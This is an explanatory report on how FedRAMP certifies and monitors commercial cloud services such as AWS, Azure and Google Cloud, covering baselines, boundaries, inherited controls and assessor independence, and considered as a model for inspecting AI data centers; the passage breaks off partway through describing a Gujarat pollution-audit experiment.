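# FedRAMP assessment and monitoring of AWS, Azure and Google Cloud, and its use as a model for inspecting AI data centers

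## What FedRAMP is and who does what

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) is the United States government's program for certifying commercial cloud services for use by federal agencies. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing and property, runs it. A cloud service is computing that a company runs in data centers and rents out over a network. It may be raw processing power and storage, the core business of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, or a finished application such as payroll software. The company that runs the service (the provider) hires a private firm (the assessor) to test it against a common set of security requirements. The provider then reports on the service's security for as long as the certification lasts. FedRAMP exists to protect federal information and does not police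 what customers compute. But because outside assessors already test the largest cloud companies' services repeatedly, it is a candidate model for treaty verification at AI data centers, meaning checks that a state or company keeps to an international agreement.

### Why the program exists

Federal law makes each agency responsible for the security of its own information, wherever it is stored. Before FedRAMP, if ten agencies wanted the same cloud service, each ran its own security review. The provider answered questions about the same locks, passwords and backups ten times, and taxpayers paid for ten reviews. In December 2011 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets policy for agencies, created FedRAMP by memorandum so that agencies could share one review. The slogan "authorize once, reuse many times" still appears in GSA's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional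 Justification*, a budget request.

For eleven years the program's authority came from that memorandum. In December 2022 Congress wrote the program into law with the FedRAMP Authorization Act, part of that year's defense bill. The Act also created the Federal Secure Cloud Advisory Committee (FSCAC), whose duties include finding ways to increase agencies' reuse of FedRAMP's work, which suggests that Congress thought agencies reused too little of it. In July 2024 OMB replaced the 2011 memorandum with M-24-15, which called for security evidence that agencies' software can read automatically and for letting providers change their services without asking permission each time. In January 2026 FedRAMP (2026) published six proposals that it described as the last major changes needed to carry out the Act and M-24-15. The Consolidated Rules, a single rulebook for the whole program, followed in June.

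By 2024 the program had only partly reduced the duplication. In its fiscal-year review, FedRAMP (2025) reported little more than 350 services certified in 13 years, final approvals that took more than a year, and a backlog of nearly 90 services. The review reprints a 2023 complaint from the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, that FedRAMP had failed to reduce duplicated effort. FedRAMP's new leadership wrote the review partly to justify replacing the old process, so it probably makes the past look worse than it was. More encouragingly, the review also reports that agencies made 350 new decisions to reuse an existing authorization in fiscal 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025), compared with 131 new authorizations under the traditional process. Reuse is the purpose of the program, but outsiders can no longer track it easily because FedRAMP stopped showing reuse figures on its public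 Marketplace, the online list of certified services, on 17 July 2026.

### One service, five parties

Suppose a company sells case-management software and wants federal customers. In the traditional route, described in FedRAMP's *CSP Authorization Playbook* (2025), the company starts by looking for a sponsor, which is one agency willing to go first. The company then proposes a sensitivity level for the data, and the agency makes its own assessment. The agency makes the final decision because it knows its mission and how much risk it can accept.

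The provider next picks an assessor. FedRAMP's older name for these firms is third-party assessment organization, or 3PAO. An accreditation body (for most of the program's life, the American Association for Laboratory Accreditation) examines assessors for competence and independence. FedRAMP publishes a list of the assessors it recognizes. The rules of January 2025 also let an agency use its own testing team or an unlisted firm if the agency's responsible official attested to that team's independence. The assessor tests the service and writes a report, but has no power to admit or reject the service.

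That power is split between the agency and FedRAMP. At the agency, a senior official called the authorizing official reads the provider's documents and the assessor's report and decides whether the agency will accept the risk of using the service. If the official accepts the risk, the agency sends a signed letter, called the authorization to operate, to the provider and FedRAMP. FedRAMP then reviews the package of documents and decides whether the service has completed the FedRAMP process. If so, FedRAMP certifies the service and lists it on the Marketplace.

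Under the 2025 playbook, a second agency interested in the service asks FedRAMP for access to the package and gets 60 days to read it. Any contractors who read it on the agency's behalf must sign a nondisclosure agreement. The agency saves by not commissioning a new test of the whole service, but its own official must still sign an authorization. After that, the agency gets permanent access so that it can keep reading the provider's monitoring reports. For the most sensitive services, the provider, not FedRAMP, stores these files and controls who can open them.

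Day to day, the provider operates the service, fixes weaknesses and reports on both. Each agency reads the reports and decides whether to keep using the service. The first agency does not have to review the reports for the others, although the playbook urges agencies that share a provider to work together. FedRAMP can withdraw the certification. In July 2026, FedRAMP (2026) named ten services whose providers had not answered a test message or several reminders, and gave the providers until 4 August to produce a correction plan or lose their certification.

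Before 2024, providers could also go through a Joint Authorization Board, made up of the chief information officers of GSA and the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security. The board reviewed some services centrally, so no single agency had to go first. After it closed, the agency route was the only one open in January 2025. The newer type of certification, 20x, restores a central route. The provider applies to FedRAMP without a sponsor, FedRAMP decides on the certification, and agencies then make their own decisions. FedRAMP can therefore certify a service under 20x before any agency has risked its own data on it, which cannot happen under the agency route.

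### Certification and acceptance of risk

Until 2026 the two decisions had nearly the same name. FedRAMP granted a "FedRAMP authorization" and an agency granted an "authorization to operate". According to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*, far too many people inside and outside government mistook the first for a blanket acceptance of risk for the whole government. The Act defines a FedRAMP authorization as a certification that a cloud product or service has completed FedRAMP's process. FedRAMP therefore changed the label on its Marketplace to "FedRAMP Certification" on 4 May 2026.

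Keeping the decisions separate is practical because the risk depends on the whole system an agency runs, and the cloud service is only one part of it. An assessor can establish that our case-management software encrypts its files and that the provider removes departed employees' accounts. But the assessor cannot know whether a given agency will use the software to store lunch menus or the names of informants, which staff will have access, or what other systems the agency will connect to it.

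Each agency must still decide for itself, but the Act's "presumption of adequacy" is meant to stop it from repeating the review. An agency must first check whether a certification already exists. If one does, the agency must presume that the assessment in the package is good enough to use in its own decision. Under M-24-15, an agency can set aside this presumption if it shows a need for security requirements beyond those in the package, or if it finds the package wholly or substantially deficient. The Act does not change the agency's legal responsibility for its information. In the example, the second agency should not pay to have the encryption tested again merely because it would prefer its own tester, but it still has to decide whether informants' names belong in the software.

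The presumption covers every level of certification. Elevate's *FedRAMP Compliance 2026*, a consultancy's summary of a notice that FedRAMP issued in February, adds that the levels indicate the scope and depth of an assessment and do not rank services by overall security.

Under the presumption, an agency with a small security team has every reason to accept the package as is, and any fault the assessor missed then passes to each agency that reuses the work. Ten separate reviews wasted effort, but they also gave agencies ten chances to find the fault.

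### Rev5, 20x and the four Classes

FedRAMP currently issues two types of certification, Rev5 and 20x. Rev5 is named after the fifth revision of SP 800-53, a National Institute of Standards and Technology catalog of security requirements, called controls. A Rev5 provider must meet a fixed set of these controls, and the assessor tests them. A 20x provider must instead show that it achieves certain security outcomes, which FedRAMP calls Key Security Indicators. It does this largely with evidence that its systems produce automatically.

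GSA announced 20x in March 2025, and by the end of that September FedRAMP had granted 13 authorizations in a first pilot for low-risk services. A second pilot, at the next level up, ran from 18 November 2025 to the end of March 2026 and drew 14 qualifying submissions (FedRAMP, 2026). FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) declared 20x generally available with the Consolidated Rules. FedRAMP announced the first full 20x certification at Class C, the level that covers most government business, only on 2 November 2026.

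In May 2026, Classes A to D replaced the older labels Low, Moderate and High, which were based on how much harm would follow if data were leaked, corrupted or unavailable.

- Class A is a pilot certification, in the description of InfusionPoints' *FedRAMP Public Notices Explained*, a contractor's guide. The idea seems to go back to a proposal of January 2026 to let agencies try out services for low-risk purposes on the strength of security assessments that the provider already holds.
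- Class B broadly succeeds Low, where a failure would do limited harm. It also takes in a lighter variant of Low for simple applications that store almost no personal information.
- Class C broadly succeeds Moderate, where the harm would be serious: significant operational damage to an agency's assets, for instance, financial loss, or harm to individuals that is neither physical nor fatal. In January 2025 nearly 80 percent of authorized services were Moderate.
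- Class D broadly succeeds High, for the most sensitive unclassified data, such as that of law enforcement, emergency services and health systems, where the harm could be severe or catastrophic.

FedRAMP adopted new letters for a reason similar to the one behind its use of the word "certification". Agencies must assign Low, Moderate or High to their own systems, and when cloud services carried the same labels, agencies could easily assume that the provider had already done that work.

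Class D does not yet exist as a regular 20x certification. In September 2026, FedRAMP was still proposing how to develop it, and it intends to include the resulting rules in a 2027 edition of the rulebook. For now, a provider that wants a new Class D certification must use Rev5.

### The transition

The Consolidated Rules apply to both Rev5 and 20x, but they take effect in stages. In December 2026, many Rev5 providers can still follow older rules in many areas. Most of the dates below come from FedRAMP's *Important Dates for the Consolidated Rules for 2026*. The February 2028 date comes from a law firm's summary, Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change* (2026).

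| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 4 July 2026 | Providers may begin to adopt the Consolidated Rules |
| 31 August 2026 | FedRAMP opens 20x applications for Classes B and C (Class A opened on 3 August) |
| 1 January 2027 | The Consolidated Rules become mandatory in general, with later dates and grace periods for some parts |
| 11 June 2027 | FedRAMP stops taking applications for new Rev5 certifications |
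| 1 February 2028 | The last grace periods end, and services that do not comply lose their certification |
| 31 December 2028 | Existing Rev5 certifications remain active until at least this date |

A few rules take effect sooner, including those on finding and fixing vulnerabilities, which are mandatory from 7 December 2026. For the last row, Crowell & Moring treat the end of 2028 as the date Rev5 expires, but FedRAMP promises only that existing certifications will last at least until then, unless it receives other instructions. FedRAMP has changed the plan before. In September 2025 it meant to retire the agency route for Rev5 Low and Moderate by the middle of fiscal 2027, and for High by September 2027. FedRAMP's newest listed public notices, dated 16 November 2026, cover services that government bodies run for one another, changes to the next 20x pilot, and an advisory group, not the Rev5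 plan.

### Size, staff and money

FedRAMP's Marketplace showed 559 certified services in mid-November 2026, 39 of them under 20x. MeriTalk's *FedRAMP Hits 500 Authorized Cloud Services* reported a total of 502 shortly before the June rules. Pete Waterman, FedRAMP's director, told MeriTalk that the goal was thousands of services within a few years.

The office that runs FedRAMP is small. In its public roadmap, last updated on 14 October 2025, FedRAMP (2025) put its funding at about $24 million for fiscal 2024. Funding for fiscal 2025 started at about $22 million but was cut to about $11 million partway through the year. For fiscal 2026, the program was allocated about $10 million, nearly all of it for staff. Its staff, including contractors, fell from 80 in January 2025 to 20 in July, then rose to 28 by the end of September (16 federal employees and 12 contractors). The target for fiscal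 2026 was 43. In Nextgov's *GSA launches second phase of FedRAMP 20x backed by OMB* (2025), Waterman expected hiring to be among the program's biggest problems.

In the same year that it lost most of its staff, FedRAMP completed 131 Rev5 authorizations, against a plan for 50. 20x can explain only a small part of the difference, since it produced 13 authorizations in that period, although GSA tells Congress that it cut the time for an authorization from over a year to about five weeks. FedRAMP's own explanation is that it moved nearly all its staff onto the backlog, and that its governing board allowed the final review to focus on whether agencies had the information they needed, rather than on eliminating all risk as before. FedRAMP's own review of each service is now narrower, and more depends on the assessor who tested the service and the agency official who reads the report.

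## Setting the requirements and the boundary

Before testing a cloud service, an assessor needs to know what requirements the service must meet and which machines and software belong to it. FedRAMP sets the requirements by choosing controls from the SP 800-53 catalog, and the provider decides which machines and software to include. The 2026 rules give the provider more freedom in both matters.

### How a baseline is built

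The catalog is a long list of controls to choose from, covering federal systems of every kind. Each control has a code. CM-08, for example, is the eighth control in the configuration management family and calls for an inventory of components. The PE family deals with physical protection. Many controls have enhancements, which are stricter additions with their own number in parentheses. FedRAMP counts each enhancement as a control.

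No system needs every control. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) selects a starting set for each level of potential harm, and FedRAMP adds to it for cloud services. At the Low level, NIST's set had 149 controls and FedRAMP added 7, according to FedRAMP's *Rev. 5 Transition Overview* (2023). FedRAMP left out the program management controls because agencies are responsible for those themselves. It also left out most of the privacy controls, which an agency can request if its data requires them.

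The result is the baseline. The lists that FedRAMP (2026) published with the Consolidated Rules are each one control shorter than the 2023 versions.

| Class (older level) | Controls in 2023 | Controls in the 2026 rules | Of these, configuration management | Of these, physical protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B (Low) | 156 | 155 | 9 | 10 |
| C (Moderate) | 323 | 322 | 27 | 19 |
| D (High) | 410 | 409 | 34 | 26 |

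The missing control is CA-05, which required providers to keep a plan of action (POA&M), a running list of known weaknesses with repair dates. FedRAMP removed the control entirely, according to a guide to the new rules by the assessment firm Schellman. The 2026 lists become mandatory for new Rev5 certifications on 1 January 2027. A service that is already certified must switch at its first independent assessment that starts after that date.

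The inventory control becomes stricter from Class B to Class D. At Class B, the provider must keep an accurate inventory of everything in the system. Class C also requires the provider to update the inventory whenever someone installs or removes a component, and to detect unauthorized hardware, software and firmware automatically. At Class D, the provider must also automate inventory maintenance and identify who is responsible for each component. The catalog includes an enhancement for automatically tracking each component's geographic location, but FedRAMP does not require it at any level.

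The number of required controls does not show how many the assessor tests. In 2023, the lighter variant of Low had the same 156 controls as ordinary Low, but the assessor tested only 66 of them and the provider attested to the other 90.

### Who fills in the blanks

Many controls contain blanks. For example, CM-08 requires the provider to review and update its inventory at a frequency that "the organization" defines. Under the older Rev5 rules, FedRAMP filled in most of these blanks itself. It required an inventory update at least monthly. At the High level, it allowed three simultaneous sessions for privileged access (which lets an administrator change the system) and two for ordinary access.

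In April 2026, FedRAMP proposed keeping the monthly inventory update for providers on the traditional process and exempting those that had opted into newer reporting methods. In June it went much further and removed the vast majority of the values it had set for its requirements. FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome of Rev5 Baseline RFCs (RFC-0026 through RFC-0030)* (2026) says it removed them because they pushed providers into building special government versions of their products. They generally came from standards that the defense and homeland security departments had agreed on before they used any commercial cloud services. FedRAMP also argues that providers promise only the required minimum. If a task is required every 30 days, a provider promises to do it every 30 days, even if its commercial service does it every day.

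FedRAMP gives no figures for the ceiling effect, only the observation that almost no providers try to exceed its values. The effect is plausible, because a provider gains little from a stricter promise and can fail an assessment by missing it. But providers still have that incentive after the change. A cautious provider that wrote "monthly" because FedRAMP required it can now write "quarterly", and the text of CM-08 does not forbid that. FedRAMP expects providers to record what they actually do and encourages them to compete on quality. Competition will only work if agencies read the values and prefer services with better ones, and the smallest agencies are the least likely to have staff for this.

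The change also makes it harder for agencies to compare services. When two services had the same baseline and values, an agency knew that both updated their inventories at least monthly. After the change, the agency has to look up each provider's choice in the Security Decision Record, where the provider explains how it meets each requirement.

Some common requirements remain. FedRAMP has moved many of its own requirements into separate rules that apply to both Rev5 and 20x, and its remaining guidance on CM-08 refers providers to the rules on monitoring, system changes and vulnerabilities. It kept a few requirements in the control guidance. For example, FedRAMP's *Identification and Authentication* still requires multi-factor login (a second proof of identity besides a password) to resist phishing.

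### A control beside a Key Security Indicator

20x replaces the long list of controls with 46 Key Security Indicators in ten groups, at least five of them optional for some providers. Under the indicator closest to CM-08, "Generating Inventories", the provider uses authoritative sources to produce a real-time inventory automatically whenever someone needs one, according to FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026).

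CM-08 is more detailed. According to the text reproduced in FedRAMP's *Configuration Management (CM)*, the inventory must reflect the system accurately, list every component exactly once, leave out components that belong to another system, and hold enough detail for tracking. The provider decides what to record about each component and how often to review the list.

Suppose our case-management company runs 200 virtual servers. To satisfy CM-08, it can keep a spreadsheet with 200 rows and show the assessor when someone last updated it. To satisfy the indicator, it could connect a program to its hosting platform's records and produce a list on the spot. If an engineer started a 201st server this morning, the program should find it, but the spreadsheet may not include it until the next review.

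Some indicators prescribe measures, although the usual description is that controls do this and indicators specify outcomes. The inventory indicator requires automation, which CM-08 itself does not. Under the indicator on login methods, which is even more prescriptive, providers should use passwordless login where feasible, and otherwise strong passwords with phishing-resistant multi-factor login. Some other indicators do specify outcomes. One requires only that information be encrypted "or otherwise secured" against unwanted access or modification, so the provider can choose the method.

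A larger difference is in the evidence. For a 20x Class C certification, the provider must have at least two automated methods of checking each indicator. For Class B, FedRAMP recommends one but does not require it. Automated checks can run every day, whereas a document describes the system only as it was when the document was written. However, the indicators also contain vague terms. Many require the provider to review something "persistently", and one requires it to demonstrate executive support for security, which is hard to measure with software. The provider therefore has considerable freedom to decide what counts as success.

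The indicators also cover some subjects thinly. FedRAMP lists related SP 800-53 controls under nearly every indicator, including nine under "Generating Inventories", but none of the 46 indicators has a physical-protection control on its list. This omission makes sense for a software company that rents its servers, but the owner of a data center is responsible for doors, guards and cables.

Class A requires much less. The provider must address seven indicators and supply a recent outside review, such as a SOC 2 Type II report. This is a common private-sector audit of how a company's security measures worked over a period.

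### Drawing the boundary

The boundary determines where the controls apply. In the older Rev5 process, the provider drew an authorization boundary diagram that showed the service's components and all data flowing into and out of the service. Providers and assessors often disagreed about what belonged inside the boundary. Schellman reports that FedRAMP never finalized its boundary guidance because stakeholders could not agree on how much protection different types of data needed.

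*Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) has the provider set the assessment boundary by applying FedRAMP's test. The provider must include every information resource that is likely to handle federal customer data, or likely to affect that data's confidentiality, integrity or availability.

In our example, the database of case files is clearly inside the boundary. The login server is also inside because an intruder who controls it could read the case files, even though it stores none of them. The system that sends software updates to the servers is inside too, because a malicious update could corrupt the data. The company's marketing website is outside if it has no connection to the service. A cluster that a provider uses only to train its own AI models would normally be outside for the same reason.

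The rules leave out several other things:

- Software that the provider delivers for installation on an agency's own machines and does not fully manage, such as a mobile app, is outside the scope of FedRAMP altogether. The app may display the same case files that the certified database protects.
- OMB can exclude whole categories of cloud products.
- Metadata, meaning data about data, such as file names and access times, counts only if it meets the same test as everything else. In an earlier draft, FedRAMP had expected most metadata to fall outside.

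The boundary depends on how "likely" is interpreted, and the provider makes that judgment first. A provider has a reason to judge narrowly, since a smaller boundary means less to document and test. FedRAMP also wants narrower boundaries, as long as they contain whatever affects federal data, because reviewing irrelevant components wastes effort. The provider must document and explain how information flows through everything inside the boundary, but the scope rules do not require it to list what it left outside. It may describe outside resources in a clearly marked supplement. An agency that reads the package can therefore check the reasons for including a component more easily than the reasons for omitting one.

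FedRAMP has also changed how it treats outside suppliers. Suppose the case-management company uses another firm's service to send email notices that contain case numbers. Under an optional checklist that FedRAMP proposed for the older process, the provider needed a plan to replace that service if it lacked a federal authorization at the same level or higher. The replacement had to have one. In the 2026 scope rule, FedRAMP instead asks the provider to document how it uses the email service, why it needs it, and what it does to reduce the risk to federal data. This is more practical for a company whose supplier will never seek certification, but it leaves more for the agency to judge.

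The scope rules have applied to new 20x certifications since 4 July 2026. For Rev5 they follow the same timetable as the new baselines, so the older diagrams will still describe many services well into 2027.

### The inventory and what an omission does

The boundary sets out in general terms what belongs to the service, and the inventory lists the actual components. The provider uses the inventory to decide which machines to scan for vulnerabilities, and the assessor uses it to decide what to test.

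Suppose an engineer sets up a temporary copy of the case database and forgets to delete it. The copy holds real case files, so it belongs inside the boundary, but nobody adds it to the inventory. The scanner works from the inventory, so it never examines the copy, and the provider has no recorded weakness to repair or report. The assessor chooses machines from the same list and so cannot choose this one. A year later, the agency reads a report that accurately describes every listed machine as in good order, while the copy still has last year's security flaws. Unlike a failed test, the omission leaves no record for anyone to follow up.

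FedRAMP's main defense against omissions is to compare records. Under the proposed checklist, the provider confirms that the scans and the inventory list the same components. It also compares the inventory with the system diagram, and the open ports found by the scans with the ports it has documented. If the scanner searches a whole range of network addresses, it may find a forgotten database that is missing from the inventory. But if it scans only the addresses in the inventory, it will miss the database and the two records will still match.

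Automatic detection of unauthorized components, required at Classes C and D, helps with the same problem. So does the 20x approach of generating the inventory from the hosting platform's own records, since the platform needs a record of each server to run it and bill for it. But if the provider has a second account with the hosting platform and never connects it to the inventory program, the inventory will omit everything in that account. Automation is better at finding forgotten machines than deliberately hidden ones, because the provider still chooses which accounts the program checks.

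### What AWS, Microsoft and Google have certified

The three largest providers drew their boundaries differently. In early 2025, Amazon's two main offerings were AWS GovCloud (US), certified at High, and its commercial regions in the eastern and western United States, certified at Moderate. GovCloud is a pair of regions that Amazon runs separately for government and other regulated customers. Microsoft also ran a separate cloud, Azure Government, but both it and commercial Azure were certified at High. Google had no separate government regions. Its commercial infrastructure was certified at High, and it offered a product, Assured Workloads, that restricts where customers' data is stored and which staff can provide support.

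Each company's certifications covered roughly a hundred services or more, such as storage, databases and virtual servers. A certification does not automatically cover every service the company offers, so an agency has to check that both the service and the region are covered. The FedRAMP Marketplace lists the current scope of each offering and names its assessor.

The difference between separate and shared regions matters for inspection. In a separate region, the assessor examines facilities and staff that serve a restricted group of customers. In a commercial region, the same buildings hold both federal data and other customers' data. FedRAMP's leadership now favors commercial services over special government versions because it hopes this will give agencies newer products.

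Most of these offerings cannot leave Rev5 yet, because 20x Class D is not open to applications, although the Consolidated Rules already require at least four automated methods of checking each indicator for that class. In May 2026, Nicole Thompson, FedRAMP's security director, said that FedRAMP had deliberately postponed the pilot for High. FedTech's *FedRAMP 20x Is Live. Now What?* (2026) explains that FedRAMP designed 20x for software companies that rely on another company's infrastructure, whereas High often involves physical data centers. Thompson did not know whether 20x would solve the problem entirely or whether Rev5 would have to remain for a significant time.

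Of the offerings described above, only Amazon's commercial regions, which hold the equivalent of Class C, are at a level where 20x is available. Even there, an infrastructure provider would have little guidance on how to show that its buildings are secure, because the indicators have no physical-protection controls behind them.

If 20x Class D is not open when FedRAMP stops taking new Rev5 applications in June 2027, a new service at the highest level will have no route to certification. Providers would also be unable to move a certified service up to Class D, because FedRAMP treats a higher Class as a new application. FedRAMP has not set an end date for existing Rev5 certifications, but it said in its June notice that they would probably end no later than 2029.

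### Inherited controls

Our case-management company has 30 employees and no data center. It rents servers in one of Amazon's certified commercial regions and wants a Rev5 Class C certification. Its baseline has 19 physical-protection controls, including limits on who can enter the building, surveillance equipment, visitor records, emergency power and fire suppression. The company cannot meet most of these itself, and Amazon is unlikely to let a small customer's assessor inspect the building.

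The case-management company inherits the controls on doors and visitor records from Amazon, whose assessor has already tested them for Amazon's own certification. The company identifies these controls as inherited and cites that certification. The company's own assessor then checks that it uses the certified service and that Amazon lists the claimed controls as inheritable, but does not test the doors again.

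The company must still prove that it meets its own share of the requirements. Amazon can keep strangers away from the servers, but it cannot stop the company from giving a former employee a working password. The company also keeps some of the physical family of controls. PE-17, for instance, covers alternate work sites such as employees' homes, and Amazon has no control over where the company's staff work. Other responsibilities are shared. Amazon may supply encryption, for example, while the company has to turn it on and decide who holds the keys.

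Older packages recorded this division in a customer responsibility matrix, a table showing who does what for each control. The 2026 rules replace it with a Secure Configuration Guide, in which the provider explains how customers should set up the service safely. The new format gives providers more freedom, but a company that builds on someone else's service may find it harder to match responsibilities control by control. A control could then go unperformed because each side thinks the other is handling it.

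Inheritance makes certification affordable for small companies. Without it, hundreds of assessors would ask to inspect the same building. Concentrating the effort also makes sense because Amazon can pay for a much more thorough examination of a building than any of its tenants could.

One weak assessment can affect every service that depends on it. Suppose Amazon's assessor accepts the visitor records without noticing that contractors use a side door with no log. The case-management company inherits the control, and so do a payroll service and a records archive in the same building. Their assessors may assess the software well, but none of them examines the door. Agencies would then see several certified services and might assume that each assessor had checked the building's physical security, when only Amazon's had.

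FedRAMP holds each provider responsible for the accuracy of its whole package, even where a third party supplied the information. A 30-person company can compare Amazon's paperwork with its own, but it has no practical way to find an undocumented entry point into Amazon's systems.

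## Accrediting the assessors and keeping them independent

If Amazon's assessor misses a side door, the companies that inherit its work are unlikely to find it. FedRAMP therefore has to decide which firms it can rely on before they test anything. The American Association for Laboratory Accreditation (A2LA), a private nonprofit, first accredits a firm, and FedRAMP then decides whether to recognize it. Since 4 July 2026, FedRAMP's rules have required it to refuse the findings of any independent assessor it has not recognized (FedRAMP, 2026). This appears to end the January 2025 exception for unlisted firms and agencies' own testing teams.

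Under FedRAMP's original scheme (2011), a board of government experts reviewed each prospective assessor's quality manual, its staff's qualifications and a written demonstration of how it would assess a sample cloud service. FedRAMP planned from the outset to hand this work to a private body and expected to begin in fiscal 2014.

### From applicant to recognized assessor

According to A2LA, a security firm that wants to assess cloud services must first spend at least a year in the Cybersecurity Inspection Body Program. During that year, A2LA examines the firm against ISO/IEC 17020, an international standard for organizations that carry out inspections. The standard covers topics such as impartiality, confidentiality and staff competence. It is not specific to computing, and A2LA also uses it to accredit forensic examiners and building inspectors.

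The standard has a new 2026 edition. A2LA lists both this edition and the 2012 one among the program's requirements, which suggests a changeover is under way. A guide to applying the standard, also on A2LA's list, still refers to the 2012 edition, and FedRAMP's rules cite the standard without a year.

A second document, R311, which A2LA publishes and enforces, adds the requirements specific to FedRAMP. It sets out the roles on an assessment team, the experience and certificates each role requires, and the training staff must complete.

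The remaining steps appear in FedRAMP's *3PAO Obligations and Performance Guide*, a training course that predates the 2026 rules. After the year ends, the firm asks A2LA to recommend it. FedRAMP can ask for more documents before it accepts or rejects the recommendation. If FedRAMP accepts, the firm attends a kickoff meeting, its staff attest in writing to their knowledge of FedRAMP and federal security law, and its assessment teams take a practical test. The firm appears on the Marketplace only after these steps.

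A2LA uses a single company, BCR Cyber, for the practical test. A team gets four hours with a simulated cloud service. It reads a shortened security plan and then checks 20 controls (the Class C baseline has 322) by examining documents, interviewing people and testing the system. That leaves at most 12 minutes per control on average. The test can show that a team recognizes common faults, but not that it could navigate a provider with a hundred services. Still, the examiners presumably know which faults the simulation contains, so they can tell what a team missed, whereas nobody has a complete list of faults in a real assessment.

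A full assessment needs at least three people: a senior assessor, a junior assessor and a penetration tester, who tries to break into the service as an attacker would. Since 2023, R311 has allowed teams of two for a few lighter assessments, according to A2LA. FedRAMP had evidently found that firms did not always send qualified people. ExecutiveGov's *FedRAMP Requires 3PAO Assessment Teams to Complete A2LA Requirements* reported that FedRAMP and A2LA would start checking the staff behind each assessment report in October 2023, and that a team could not mix qualified and unqualified members. The 2026 rules treat any work by an unqualified person as invalid.

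Qualified staff have not always produced good work either. At a meeting with assessors in fiscal 2024, FedRAMP complained of persistent problems with documents and testing, which forced providers to submit packages several times. The assessors complained about the cost of training junior staff. The resulting proposal to revise R311 addressed both complaints. It would have required a senior assessor to have five years' experience and two certificates, and a penetration tester to have two years' experience, one certificate and a pass in a new individual exam. It would also have dropped the certificates for junior assessors and cut annual training from 32 hours to 24, while focusing that training on subjects where FedRAMP often found mistakes, such as boundaries and encryption. Cutting training is an odd response to poor testing unless much of the old training was irrelevant.

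### Staying recognized

The requirements below took effect on 4 July 2026, with no grace period, and apply to assessors of both Rev5 and 20x services.

| Requirement | If the assessor falls short |
|---|---|
| Pass a surveillance assessment by A2LA every year | It has 75 days to correct the faults. After that, the Marketplace shows it as "In Remediation" and it must send FedRAMP a correction plan |
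| Pass a full reassessment by A2LA every two years | The same |
| Complete at least two assessments for Class B, C or D every two years | FedRAMP warns the firm when it is within six months of losing recognition, and removes recognition if it does not accept the firm's plan |
| Wait two years after advising on a service before assessing it | FedRAMP may require a meeting or a correction plan, or revoke recognition |
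| Report foreign ownership, control or influence every year, and any change within 48 hours | The rule specifies no penalty |

A firm whose accreditation lapses loses its recognition immediately.

The minimum of two assessments is aimed at firms that obtain accreditation only to sell advice to providers. Some companies had done this, although A2LA does not examine whether a firm gives good advice. FedRAMP (2026) first proposed a minimum of three and reduced it after public comment. The two-year period starts no earlier than June 2026, so no firm can lose recognition under this rule before mid-2028.

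The two-year gap between advising and assessing prevents a firm from assessing its own work. If our 40-person firm designs the login system for a provider's cloud service in March 2027, it cannot assess that service until March 2029. The rule also discourages the firm from selling advice after an assessment, because it could not assess the service again for two years. But the rule applies only to the same cloud service, so the firm may advise a provider on its payroll product while assessing its email product, even if the advisory contract is worth more than the assessment.

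The FedRAMP Authorization Act requires assessors to report foreign interests. An assessor sees detailed plans of systems that hold government data, along with their unrepaired weaknesses. A foreign owner could use that information or pressure the firm to leave something out of its assessment. The rules do not set a level of foreign ownership that disqualifies a firm.

### Corrective action and revocation

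FedRAMP's older guide describes three stages of discipline. For minor faults, such as incomplete testing or poor documentation, FedRAMP calls the firm to a consultation. The firm then has ten business days to submit a plan that explains the causes and how it will fix them. FedRAMP's director must approve the plan, and A2LA sees it when it next assesses the firm.

If the faults recur, or the firm does not complete its plan, FedRAMP places the firm in remediation. It marks the firm's status on the Marketplace, writes to the provider and the agency concerned, and stops reviewing the affected package. It accepts no new work from the firm until the director approves a formal plan. This pause can delay several other providers that hired the firm.

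FedRAMP revokes a firm's recognition for severe faults or for failing to complete the formal plan. Since 2023, a firm that loses recognition has had to work under A2LA's standards for at least a year before reapplying, according to DWT's *FedRAMP Updates 3PAO Standards for Cloud Service Provider Assessments* (2023), a law firm's summary. FedRAMP's *A2LA Updates the R311* (2023) added that a second revocation is permanent. The 2026 rules keep the permanent ban and the same kinds of corrective action, but they let A2LA set the conditions for reapplying after a first revocation and mention only that the firm may need "extended time".

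The public has little way to tell how often FedRAMP uses these powers. The Marketplace lists the currently recognized firms and marks those in remediation, but under the older procedure a revoked firm disappears from the list. FedRAMP listed 19 public notices between February and 16 November 2026, and none announces a sanction on an assessor. This is weak evidence that no sanctions occurred, because under the older procedure FedRAMP informs the firm, the provider and the agency by letter.

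### The provider as customer

The main objection to this system is that the provider chooses its assessor, negotiates the fee and pays it. FedRAMP described the same arrangement in 2012, when the provider signed a contract with its assessor and then notified the program. A firm that reports many weaknesses may lose next year's contract to one that reports fewer. Even without lying, an assessor can favor the provider by accepting a thin explanation, choosing an easier sample or rating a serious weakness as moderate.

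FedRAMP's performance standards require assessments "not influenced by provider demands", but the assessing firm still needs the provider's business. The minimum of two assessments in two years adds to the pressure on small firms. If our 40-person firm loses its only client, it could eventually lose its recognition as well as the fee.

A2LA also depends on fees from the assessors it examines, but this conflict of interest is milder. A cloud provider can change its assessor, while an assessor cannot switch to a more lenient accreditor because FedRAMP accepts only A2LA accreditation.

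### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on how this kind of arrangement affects auditors comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator. Since 1996 the state had required highly polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited in three seasons, measured pollution in the air and wastewater, and sent a report to the factory and the regulator.

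Gujarat had strict safeguards on paper. Auditors needed technical degrees, and the regulator recertified each team every two years. A team could audit at most 15 factories a year, and a firm could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. The regulator could decertify an auditor for inaccurate reports and void its reports on other factories.

Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (then roughly $480) for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant would cost up to about 40,000 rupees. The low price suggested that many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

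The researchers divided 473 factories at random into two groups of nearly equal size. In one group, factories went on choosing and paying their auditors. In the other, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
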